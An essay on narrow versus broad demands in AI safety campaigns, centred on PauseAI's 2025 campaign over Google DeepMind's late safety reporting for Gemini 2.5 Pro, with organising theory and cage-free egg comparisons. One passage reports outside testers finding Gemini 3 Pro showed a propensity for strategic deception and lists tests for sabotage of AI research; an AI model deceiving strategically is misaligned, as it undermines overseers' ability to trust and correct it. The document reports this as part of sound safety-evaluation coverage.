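# Narrow, near-term demands in AI policy campaigns, compared with broad ones

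## What a campaign demand is, and what AI campaigners have asked for

Since 2023, a growing number of advocacy groups have campaigned about the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and of the superintelligence it may lead to. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (TPR, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI systems more intelligent than humans in all domains. Many campaigners think such systems could escape human control, and some expect human extinction to follow. Because campaigners don't build the models or write the laws, they have to ask others to act. They differ in how much they ask for. Some want a single company to publish a safety document, while others want governments to forbid a whole line of research.

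A demand, or "ask", as campaigners often call it, is the specific act a campaign wants a named decision-maker to carry out. The target is the person or body with the power to grant it. The ultimate goal is the outcome the group is working towards, which may be far larger than its current demand. Community organisers have long separated the goal from the demand. Midwest Academy (2015), an American school for organisers, has campaigners write down their ultimate goal (affordable housing for all, in its example) separately from what they are trying to win now (a state housing trust fund).

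An early AI campaign shows how a demand differs from a target and an ultimate goal. In June 2024 The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, targeted Cognition, a startup that makes Devin, an AI agent that writes and runs code largely on its own. The group couldn't find a safety policy from Cognition, which hadn't answered its emails. It demanded that Cognition release the kind of safety policy most leading developers already had, based on testing the product for dangerous abilities. The ultimate goal was an industry in which companies compete to be safest, and beyond that regulation, which the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the most promising solution. Johnston was also a volunteer and board member at PauseAI, a group that wants frontier development to stop, so the modest demand didn't reflect how worried he was. By the group's own later account, the campaign got an acceptable use policy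 from Cognition and little else.

A commenter objected to the choice of target at the time, pointing out that Cognition seemed to build on other companies' models, so most of the danger lay with those models' developers. Johnston largely agreed about where the danger lay, but said that campaigns against larger targets probably need more resources to win, and that Cognition was too small to ignore a campaign.

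Organisers also disagree about what counts as a target. Midwest Academy insists that a target be a named person, never an institution. Johnston identifies the target by asking which institution could end the campaign by adopting its demands. AI campaigners target both people and institutions, and "target" here covers either.

### How specific, and how much of the problem

Arguments about demands often confuse two properties, specificity and coverage. Specificity is how exactly the wording states who must do what by when, so that an outsider could check whether it was done. Coverage is how much of the danger would go away if the target fully complied. "Make AI safe" covers everything but is vague, while "Publish the test report on release day" is specific but covers little. A pause, meaning a temporary halt to the development of more capable frontier models, can be specific and also cover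 a lot.

The writer Robin Sloan joined a San Francisco march in 2026 because its demand was an objective that somebody could conceivably meet. He wrote that he would have stayed away from a march about "AI BAD". Many protests are closer to that kind. The crowd outside Anthropic's offices in November 2026 wanted strict regulation, public accountability and a guarantee of human control, according to Africanews' *US* (2026). The British group Pull The Plug, in *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, wants the government to "listen to the people and regulate AI", which a minister could claim to have done with almost any bill.

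Compare the proposal that PauseAI (2024) published. It would stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, unless their safety can be guaranteed. A model counts as more powerful if it meets any of these tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model);
- its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic);
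- its developers or others expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

An inspector could in principle count parameters and operations, but expected capability is a matter of judgement. So is the condition for lifting the pause, because the proposal doesn't specify what would guarantee safety. The proposal is still much more exact than "regulate AI", and it covers far more than a demand for a safety document from Cognition.

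Coverage is harder to agree on than specificity, because it depends on what people think the danger is. In March 2023 an open letter urged all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Most readers saw this as an enormous demand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little.

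Here, a narrow demand asks for a single limited, checkable act that its target could carry out soon without an unbearable burden. A broad demand is meant to deal with the whole danger, even if it is clearly worded. Coverage means how far a demand addresses the feared loss of control of advanced AI. The main kinds of AI demand fall roughly as follows.

| Kind of demand | Specificity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
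| Disclosure (publish a safety policy or test results) | High: anyone can check whether the document is out | Small: the company may still build what it likes |
| Outside audits | Medium: depends on who audits, what they see and when | Small if auditors only report, large if they can stop work |
| Legal liability for harm | Medium: turns on which harms count and what standard of fault applies | Partial: works through the fear of being sued |
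| Limits on data centres | High for one site or a fixed cap, low for general opposition | Small for one site, large for a worldwide cap on computing power |
| Pause | High if it has a threshold and a condition for ending | Large while it lasts, provided all the major developers stop |
| Ban on superintelligence | Medium: must define something nobody has built | Largest |

A disclosure demand lets a company build whatever it wants as long as it tells people about it. Aud demands can fall almost anywhere on the coverage scale. *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes that an international network of government institutes oversee audits of models, security and company governance, with authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable, which is close to demanding a pause. PauseAI lists liability as a further measure, reasoning that developers will take more care if they are held responsible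 for crimes committed with their systems. Liability could not be enforced after human extinction, however, because nobody would be left to sue.

Someone with other worries would also fill in the table differently. For example, a ban on superintelligence would do very little about surveillance or the theft of copyrighted work, two of Pull The Plug's complaints.

### The groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, starting with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its stated goal, according to *About Us*, is to pause frontier AI development until people can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. It usually targets governments. It has timed protests to the international AI summits, including one across thirteen countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and its 2024 proposal calls for a treaty among all UN member states. It has also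 protested at the offices of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. National chapters such as PauseAI US run their own campaigns.

Stop the AI Race aims to end the race between AI companies. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025. The group's event page lists one demand: that every CEO publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other lab does the same. The group addresses this demand to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

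This demand is hard to place on the two scales. A CEO could grant it with one sentence at a press conference, but the pause promised in that sentence is about as large as demands get, and it starts only if everyone else joins. The demand seems specific about the statement but rather loose about the pause. Its wording has also varied. Sloan's version has every other major lab in the world pausing "credibly", and Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, added China to the condition before a march in July. SFist (2026) complained that the organisers hadn't been explicit about what they wanted a pause to accomplish.

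ControlAI is a nonprofit that briefs lawmakers. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that its mission is to avert the risk of extinction from superintelligence, which they believe requires an international prohibition. Because this is too far off to tackle directly, ControlAI works toward intermediate goals that it can count. At the end of each briefing, its staff ask the lawmaker to publicly support a campaign statement, and 120 had done so when the paper was written. This request, too, is small, although ControlAI is open about the size of its larger goal. It had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 (ControlAI, 2026) and has since drafted a British bill to ban superintelligence.

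The Midas Project calls itself a watchdog working to ensure that AI benefits everybody and not just the companies developing it. It usually targets companies. It targeted Cognition, a small one, and has since spent much of its effort on OpenAI. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) announced a joint report on OpenAI by the Midas Project and another campaign group.

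The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is the oldest of these groups. TPR describes it as focused on mathematical approaches to making advanced AI safe, which fits its earlier work better than its recent public role. It now wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, and no other demand here is both as large and as detailed. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) sets out MIRI's case for a treaty and an international body to enforce bans on large-scale training, and acknowledges that checking compliance would be hard. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) provides a draft text with a commentary and precedents for each article, and acknowledges that many of the numerical thresholds are best guesses.

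The Future of Life Institute organised the six-month pause letter of 2023. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* notes that the physicist Max Tegmark heads the institute. Its stated mission is to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks. The letter targeted AI laboratories, but the institute also lobbies governments. Tegmark testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk.

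### From private influence to public campaigning

Most of this street-level activity is recent. People worried about advanced AI used to work mainly from the inside, as safety researchers at AI companies, as officials or at think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, written in late 2025, credits that approach with results such as the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. It also describes those results as fragile, since President Trump rescinded the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. In August 2025, an industry-funded network of political funds launched with more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to AI.

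Some advocates concluded that they needed public pressure. Others thought this was a mistake. Transformer cites the researcher Anton Leicht, who expected a popular movement to end up promoting unworkable proposals. The movement grew anyway. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a gathering in Washington (Brumfiel, 2026, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*). In October, protesters across the United States called for a freeze, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

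The inside work left something that public campaigners could use, namely a set of practices and promises against which to measure a company.

The oldest of these is the model card, a document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed it so that developers, regulators and users could make well-informed comparisons between models. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the original card's nine parts, which include the model's details, intended use, evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats. For a frontier model, campaigners care most about the account of safety testing.

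This testing is most useful before release, when the developer can still fix a problem or hold the model back. Pre-deployment testing means testing by the developer or by outsiders before the public can use a model. The best-known outside tester is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, a government body that is now part of the Cabinet Office. It had started pre-deployment testing by February 2024. Its staff examine whether a model can help with cyber-attacks or with chemical and biological misuse, how well it acts on its own, and whether its safeguards hold. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all worked with it, according to AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that AISI didn't intend its evaluations to certify models as "safe" or "unsafe", and that it would keep its methods confidential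 and publish only selected results. The public may not learn what a test found unless the developer or AISI discloses it.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest thing to a common promise on these issues. The UK government announced them with South Korea on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies signed up to the voluntary commitments, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to report capabilities and limitations publicly.

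On the two scales, the commitments reach quite far, but much of the wording is loose. Companies should consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". They may withhold information where publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The text sets a deadline for the framework but none for reporting on an individual model, and it has no penalties. To show that a company has broken a commitment, a campaigner must first argue about what the company promised, as PauseAI did when it accused Google DeepMind of a breach in June 2025.

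## PauseAI's 2025 demand that Google DeepMind report its safety tests

PauseAI's accusation rested on two paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. In paragraph I, as reproduced by AGORA, companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before deployment. The same paragraph contains the loose "as appropriate" wording on outside evaluations, which could come from independent testers, home governments, or other bodies those governments consider suitable. In paragraph VIII, companies promised to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing those risks.

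This wording left Google some room for interpretation. The drafters defined "frontier AI" and "home government" but not "deploying". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Google's is therefore the US government, and the UK's AISI has no special claim to test Google's models. A company could also argue that one general account of its work with outsiders satisfies paragraph VIII, without a new one for each model. But paragraph VIII lacks the exception for commercial secrets that applies to the neighbouring promise of public transparency, so silence is harder to excuse.

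### A release without a report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. The company said the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins" and, according to TIME, opened it within days to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. It published nothing about safety tests. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card once it had collected feedback and launched the model properly.

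Journalists took up the matter well before PauseAI's protest. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune on 9 April, reported that Google hadn't answered when asked whether AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini, but this time a spokesperson said only that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

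Nolan and Kahn also judged Google against a pledge it made at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. That pledge expressly covers individual models, so it arguably supports the complaint better than the Seoul text does. PauseAI still based its case on the Seoul text. According to its *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, it did so to protect the legitimacy of the international AI summits and make future regulation easier to pass.

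Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Fortune counted six pages and TIME counted eight. The card had only a brief section on safety and didn't mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations, and concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, though not to a dangerous level. Google also mentioned "third-party external testers" in the document, but didn't say who they were or whether AISI was among them. A longer technical report followed in late June, but according to PauseAI, none of the reports up to then named the testers.

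In its background paper *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I, by reporting late and initially leaving out external testing, and of explicitly violating paragraph VIII, by not disclosing whether governments were involved even after reporters asked. The charge about paragraph VIII is stronger, because by late June Google had published a good deal about its own tests but still hadn't answered a simple question reporters had asked in April about AISI.

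### The protest and its three demands

On 30 June PauseAI members gathered outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London, and staged a mock trial on the doorstep. Their message to the company was "Stick to your commitments". They had three demands, which PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* lists. Google DeepMind should:

1. define "deployment" clearly, so that a model counts as deployed once the public can access it;
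2. publish a specific timeline for when safety evaluation reports will come out for all future models;
3. state, for each release, which government agencies and independent third parties are involved in testing, and exactly when they do their tests.

The definition would have closed the gap Doshi used, since an "experimental" model open to everyone would count as deployed. The demand for a timeline doesn't specify how soon a report must appear, so Google could have complied by promising one within a year of each release. The demand for testers' names and dates is the most exact of the three, and an outsider could check it against every new model card.

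None of the demands would have required Google to run another test, share a model with AISI or delay a release. A company that used no outside testers could have met the third demand by saying so.

On the same page as these demands, PauseAI restated its ultimate goal, a moratorium on frontier development, but said the one thing it needed right now was basic accountability. It conceded that current models weren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. But it argued that if the public lets companies ignore their promises while the risks are fairly low, the public will have little hope of holding them to anything once the systems could threaten human survival.

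A year later, Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, gave a more tactical reason in *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller 2026). He wrote that the chapter may push for smaller measures because they make AI safer directly and can increase PauseAI's influence or credibility, and he gave the DeepMind campaign as his example. The pause remained the chapter's main demand.

PauseAI predicted that more than 100 people would attend the protest, and its sign-up page showed 100 going, but a roundup of AI protests that summer put attendance at about 60. PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet, which could be true at either figure, because Miller recalls that the largest one before that summer drew fewer than 50.

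*Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* (Loubser), the local newspaper's report, includes PauseAI's accusation that Google broke promises from Seoul, but none of the group's three narrow demands. It opens with campaigners who want a pause and fear that everybody could die. Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, asked for the kind of regulation that a meat packer or a hairdresser has. Ella Hughes, the organiser, talked about law graduates who couldn't find work. Google DeepMind's reply was just as general. A spokesperson told the paper that the company continued to evolve its testing and reporting and would keep providing information to support responsible use of its models.

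### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI volunteers then emailed their members of Parliament and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The group released the letter on 29 August with 60 parliamentarians' names, and the online version, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now has 63. The signatories come from more than ten parties, both houses at Westminster, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They include former defence secretary Lord Browne, digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron and the Bishop of Oxford.

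The letter repeated the three demands word for word. Its signatories didn't ask for a pause, although they cited researchers who put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at 10% or more. They argued that a frontier system anyone on the internet can use has been deployed in every meaningful sense, whatever Google calls it. They wrote that a "minimal" model card had appeared a month after the release, but it appeared after 22 days. They also left out the 17 pages of results that Google had added in April.

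The letter's most concrete result was a disclosure Google made in reply to questions from TIME, which reported the story first. Google said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and with AISI, but that AISI had received it only after the release on 25 March. Google had thus answered part of the third demand for this one model, five months late and through its press office. The answer made its position look worse, because the public had been able to use the model before the government's testers could.

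A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The statement doesn't specify when the checks happen, so it could be true even of a model that AISI saw only after release. Google had earlier called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate", according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, which quotes Fortune.

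Google has a reasonable defence on paragraph I. It maintains that it tested the model itself before release, and the words "as appropriate" leave the use of outside evaluators largely to its own judgement. PauseAI's sign-up page for the protest overstated this commitment, describing it as a pledge to test models with independent evaluators before release. Google's conduct is harder to defend under paragraph VIII. Its best argument is that the promise to explain had no deadline, so an explanation in August would still fulfil it. But few people would read the promise that way if the company had refused to answer the same question in April.

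Some critics thought the campaign focused on the wrong moment. They argued that much of the danger from a powerful model arises while the company is using it internally, before the public sees it. They also argued that requiring reports on release day could rush the tests, and they preferred a fixed period of perhaps a month. The letter's demand for a timeline allows for such a period, so the objection about rushed tests applies more to its complaint about lateness than to its demands. The objection about internal use does apply to the demands, because all three concern models that the public can already use or that Google is about to release.

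Miller, the group's director, told TIME that it was also concerned about other developers that had published late or not at all, but had picked Google because DeepMind's London headquarters was close by. In the same interview he said that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and that it was time for real regulation. He was therefore using Google's broken voluntary promise to argue for a law on the same day that his group asked the company to honour it. The Labour politician Peter Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests. He later became technology secretary, but by February 2025 the government's plans for regulation had been delayed.

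### What Google published for Gemini 3 and 3.1

Google released its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, less than three months after the letter. The release was the first big test of whether Google would meet the three demands.

Google doesn't appear to have published the definition of "deployment" that PauseAI asked for, but its handling of Gemini 3 was closer to granting the demand. It treated a public preview as a release that needed a report. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* announced the model "in preview" across the company's products that same day, and this time Google released the safety documents with it. Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, copied benchmark results from a card that was briefly online that day, and The Stack quoted the separate safety report in its launch coverage.

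Google DeepMind hasn't clearly committed to doing so again. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company says it runs its main risk tests for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, a phrase that leaves open whether an experimental release counts. In a footnote to *Model cards*, its index of these documents, the company still says it released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

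The second demand has had a similar result. Google does not appear to have published a timetable, but the wait for a report fell from 22 days to none. Google can drop this practice more easily than it could a promise, however, and there was soon an exception. Google announced Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons at greater length, together with Gemini 3 Pro, but held it back from paying subscribers so that safety testers could try it first. When a much stronger version of Deep Think reached subscribers some months later, the newsletter writer Zvi looked for safety results and at first found none, as he wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. He quoted Nathan Calvin, who wondered if he had missed the system card.

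The case also shows that a definition would have to specify when an upgrade counts as a new model. Google says it reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Letting a company make that judgment itself would also let it decide whether it has to issue a new report.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, published in February 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach, known limitations and acceptable uses. This is a sensible way to document a small update, but readers have to work out which statements about the older model still hold for the newer one.

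Google moved furthest on the third demand, to name the testers, but did not fully meet it. In April it had given no names. On the day Gemini 3 launched, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google had named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside testers of the model. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), a December post by two Google DeepMind staff, listed the same three followed by "and more".

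The safety report contains much more about outside testing than the April documents did. It summarises what outsiders found on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, on hacking, on harmful manipulation, on the sabotage of AI research and on deception. Each summary identifies the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader can't match a finding to the organisation that made it. A reader of Zvi's newsletter complained about this and wondered whether any government institute was among the testers. The report gives no dates for the outside tests, but it discloses that testers worked on "a similar earlier version" of the model, which suggests that at least some of them had access before the launch. Google adds that the final version was not materially more capable.

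Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's own experts reviewed this finding and judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model is poor at acting stealthily and at working out its own situation. The testers' names matter because anyone who wanted a second opinion would have to know which organisation to ask. Even so, the public didn't get this kind of information when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Google also disclosed in the same report that the new model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, where its predecessors had solved six. This took it past the warning level that Google sets below its threshold for serious danger, although it solved none of 13 harder challenges from start to finish.

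### How much the campaign had to do with it

Miller points out that AISI had pre-deployment access to Gemini 3 Pro "a couple of months" after the letter. He calls this notable but does not claim that the letter caused it, although an automatic summary beneath his post misrepresents the remark as a claim of partial credit.

None of the three demands asked Google to give AISI access. If the campaign led Google to do so, it worked indirectly: the letter gave TIME a reason to ask, the answer embarrassed Google, and the company avoided a repeat with its next flagship model. This is plausible, because Nolan and Kahn had asked about AISI in April and got no answer, whereas Google answered TIME when sixty parliamentarians were about to go public. Google's answer to TIME is the best-supported of the effects PauseAI could claim.

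Google's earlier improvements were not responses to the protest. The model card of 16 April, the longer results of 28 April and the first mention of outside testers all came at least two months before it. Press criticism may have sped them up, or Google may have been following the plan Doshi had described. According to Nolan, Google had said in May that a fuller technical report was coming, so the late June report wasn't a response to the protest either.

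Google's existing relationship with AISI may also explain the access to Gemini 3 Pro. Isaac and Larter date the partnership to AISI's founding in November 2023, and AISI had evaluated earlier Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been a lapse in an established practice, in which case Google would have resumed the practice with Gemini 3 Pro even without a letter. It isn't clear how established the practice was. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed to give AISI access before release hadn't yet done so.

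In December 2025 Google DeepMind and AISI signed a broader research agreement that includes access to the company's proprietary models. They had probably been negotiating for some time, perhaps while Google was preparing Gemini 3. But the letter could also have helped, since AISI would have been in a stronger position to ask for early access after parliamentarians complained publicly that it might not be getting any.

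The EU's AI Act could explain some of the reporting. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors changes to platforms' documents, connects the safety disclosures for Gemini 3.1 Pro to the act, which requires developers to carry out and document safety evaluations. The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, between the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which is consistent with the fuller documentation. The act explains much less well why a British institute got a model early, since the UK is outside the EU and the European Commission oversees those duties.

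The difference between the two releases may also have had causes unrelated to the letter. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro quickly, as an experiment, while Gemini 3 was a planned flagship launch with more time to prepare the paperwork. The company had also revised its safety framework in September 2025, and it says its tests of Gemini 3 Pro followed the new version. That revision came out less than a month after the letter, so it was probably well under way before the letter was published.

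The most useful evidence would be the dates on which AISI received each Gemini model, compared with the release dates. Google and AISI both know these dates. If AISI received the models that preceded 2.5 Pro before their release, the return-to-normal explanation becomes much more likely. If it usually received them late, something changed in the autumn of 2025, and the letter is a plausible cause. It would also help to know when Google decided to give AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro, which emails or the recollections of staff on either side could establish. A decision made before 29 August can't have been a response to the letter.

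Comparing Google with other developers would help to test the role of the law, because the EU's duties apply to every large developer that sells in Europe, while the letter went only to Google. If companies that no campaign had singled out also began to publish on release day that autumn, the law or a general change in industry practice would be the better explanation. An improvement at Google alone would favour causes specific to Google, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the letter from that of the Fortune articles, because both pressed Google over the same model. Somebody inside Google would have to explain which one worried the company.

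## The case for a narrow, attainable demand

PauseAI wants a moratorium on frontier development, but in 2025 it asked Google for a definition, a timetable and the names of some testers. Community organisers have defended choosing narrow demands like these for more than fifty years. Their best-known handbook, Saul Alinsky's *Rules for Radicals*, came out in 1971, after Alinsky had spent three decades organising poor neighbourhoods in Chicago and other American cities.

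Alinsky defined an issue as something people can do something about. People in a slum may have plenty of serious problems, but as long as they feel powerless, they resign themselves to what he called a "bad scene". He saw the organiser's job as breaking the bad scene up into issues that are "specific, immediate, and realizable", and building an organisation by fighting for them.

Alinsky didn't think one narrow issue was enough. He wrote that an organisation that stops acting dies of factions and conferences, and he called a single issue "a fatal strait jacket" because nobody can keep up constant action on it. A single issue also limits who joins, because many people who sympathise with a cause don't care enough to work for it. His advice therefore supports a run of narrow demands on different matters, which is awkward for groups that formed around one fear.

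The Midwest Academy works in the same tradition, and other groups have widely copied its criteria for choosing an issue. ActionPA's *Campaign Selection Criteria* explains sixteen of them. A good issue is winnable, meaning that members can see from the start that they have a good chance of winning, or at least a good strategy. It has a clear target and a time frame. Winning brings an improvement that people can see and feel, and that they believe they won themselves rather than through lawyers and experts. It should also alter the relations of power. University of Wisconsin Extension's *Choosing an Issue* (2018) is a yes-or-no checklist of such criteria and advises going ahead despite a "no" only for compelling reasons.

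A demand for a safety report does well on the criteria of target, timing and winnability, but badly on many of the others. Few people feel the lack of a model card, fewer feel it deeply, and publishing one saves nobody money. AI campaigners who cite this tradition in support of such a demand are therefore applying only some of its criteria.

### Why the size of a problem matters

The psychologist Karl Weick supplied a theory for the organisers' instinct in *Small Wins* (1984). He argued that people who describe a social problem at its full size to spur others into action often make useful action less likely, partly because people can keep track of only so much. In his description of hunger, nobody can see where to begin, because growing more food takes more energy, which raises the price of food and puts it out of reach of the people who needed it.

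The rest of Weick's explanation concerns arousal, roughly how tense and alert people are. Weick relied on the Yerkes-Dodson law, a psychological generalisation that performance improves as arousal rises, up to a point, and then gets worse. That point comes sooner for harder tasks. Very aroused people fall back on the responses they learned first and mistake new situations for old ones. Calling a problem serious therefore helps when people already know what to do about it, but Weick thought it better to give them a smaller problem when they don't. Most volunteers don't know how to control a superintelligence, but they can write to a member of Parliament about a missing report.

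His remedy was the small win, "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". One of his examples is William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who had a mandate to clean up everything. Ruckelshaus found an obscure 80-year-old law on water pollution and used it to announce lawsuits against five large cities on the agency's first day. Air pollution was more visible, but he could act on water at once, and the agency built on that early progress in its later work.

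Weick also borrowed a fable to show why small wins last. Someone counting a thousand sheets of paper loses count at every interruption. If they count in one run, they could have to recount as many as 999 sheets. If they put the sheets into stacks of 100, the most they must recount is nine stacks and 99 loose sheets, or 108 items. If they also divide the stacks of 100 into stacks of ten, the most they must recount is 27 items. A change of government is a similar interruption, and it can wipe out a large reform that is nearly finished while leaving several small, finished ones in place.

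Weick's essay is only suggestive, because it drew on laboratory findings about individuals and anecdotes about organisations, and didn't compare campaigns that asked for little with campaigns that asked for a lot. In one of his cases, DuPont's rayon plants, minor technical changes produced over two thirds of the cost savings, but these improvements had almost stopped ten to fifteen years after a major change. Weick acknowledged that the small innovations may have depended on the large ones.

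### How a narrow demand puts pressure on a target

Organisers usually explain winning by how the target weighs refusing against agreeing. In Labor Notes' *Lesson 4*, part of a training course for union activists, the decision-maker gives in once saying no has become harder than saying yes. A campaign with sixty people on a pavement can't make saying no nearly as hard as one with thousands of members can, so it does better to demand something that is easy to grant.

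Naming a single target also matters, because it limits excuses. Alinsky complained that in a complicated society everyone responsible for a wrong can pass the blame on. When his allies attacked segregation in Chicago's schools, they singled out the superintendent, Benjamin Willis. Alinsky was later alarmed to think that Willis could have blamed the city's segregated neighbourhoods, which would have taken fifteen years to change. He advised campaigners to "freeze" the target and ignore questions about why they weren't attacking somebody else.

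AI companies can make a similar excuse. When campaigners ask a chief executive to pause, the executive can point to rival firms, to China or to the government, and may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But the executive can't blame a competitor for the company's own missing test report. Freezing a target works only if the target has the power to grant the demand. Otherwise it produces a lot of anger and no result.

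Narrow demands also make it easier to prove that a company broke its promise. Another of Alinsky's rules was to make opponents live up to their own book of rules, which is easier when the rules are exact. In *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*, Humane World for Animals could state that Kroger, a large American grocery chain, had failed to meet its public commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025. If Kroger had promised to treat hens better, the two sides would still be arguing about what "better" meant. PauseAI had to argue with Google in this way because the Seoul commitments are so loosely worded.

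A limited demand can also attract people who reject the campaign's ultimate goal. Weick observed that people can accept a specific outcome while disagreeing with the values behind it or the larger aims it is meant to serve. Sixty parliamentarians could sign PauseAI's letter about Google DeepMind without wanting a pause. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the signatures how many would support a pause, so a group would be mistaken to count them as sixty votes for its ultimate goal.

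Finally, winning is supposed to keep a group going. Weick retells a story in which Alinsky persuaded a demoralised neighbourhood to picket for the return of an infant medical service. Alinsky knew that the authorities would restore it if anyone asked, but the residents needed the experience of demanding something and getting it. The success energised them. Weick adds that winners tend to attract money and allies, so their next demand can be slightly larger.

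Officials and managers may also become easier to reach once they have worked with a group. In the forum discussion *Cage-free in the US*, an employee of The Humane League, an American animal charity, gives the example of Carrefour. The retailer worked on cage-free housing for chickens and then for quail. The evidence for all of this is rather thin. It is mostly stories from people who run campaigns, and these don't show how many volunteers would have stayed after a defeat.

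### The cage-free egg campaigns

Animal welfare groups have used this method on a much larger scale than AI campaigners have. The Humane League wants to end the abuse of animals raised for food, but it and its allies asked restaurants, hotels, grocers and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain year. They usually approached a company privately first and campaigned publicly against it if it refused.

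The demand suited food companies because they could meet it by changing what they ordered and leaving farmers to adapt. Many companies also gave themselves close to a decade, so a manager could agree to the pledge years before the company had to pay most of the cost. Companies have made over 3,000 such commitments, according to the Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition that The Humane League founded in 2016 and that now has 84 member organisations in 72 countries.

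A demand's exact wording and geographic scope both matter a great deal. The European Union has banned battery cages since 2012 but still allows "enriched" cages, so a company that gave up battery cages there might only be following the law, whereas "cage-free" excludes both kinds. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release, names ten international companies that promised to buy only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and haven't confirmed doing so in Asia. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%, from 2023. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels met its commitment in 2025, but none in Greater China did.

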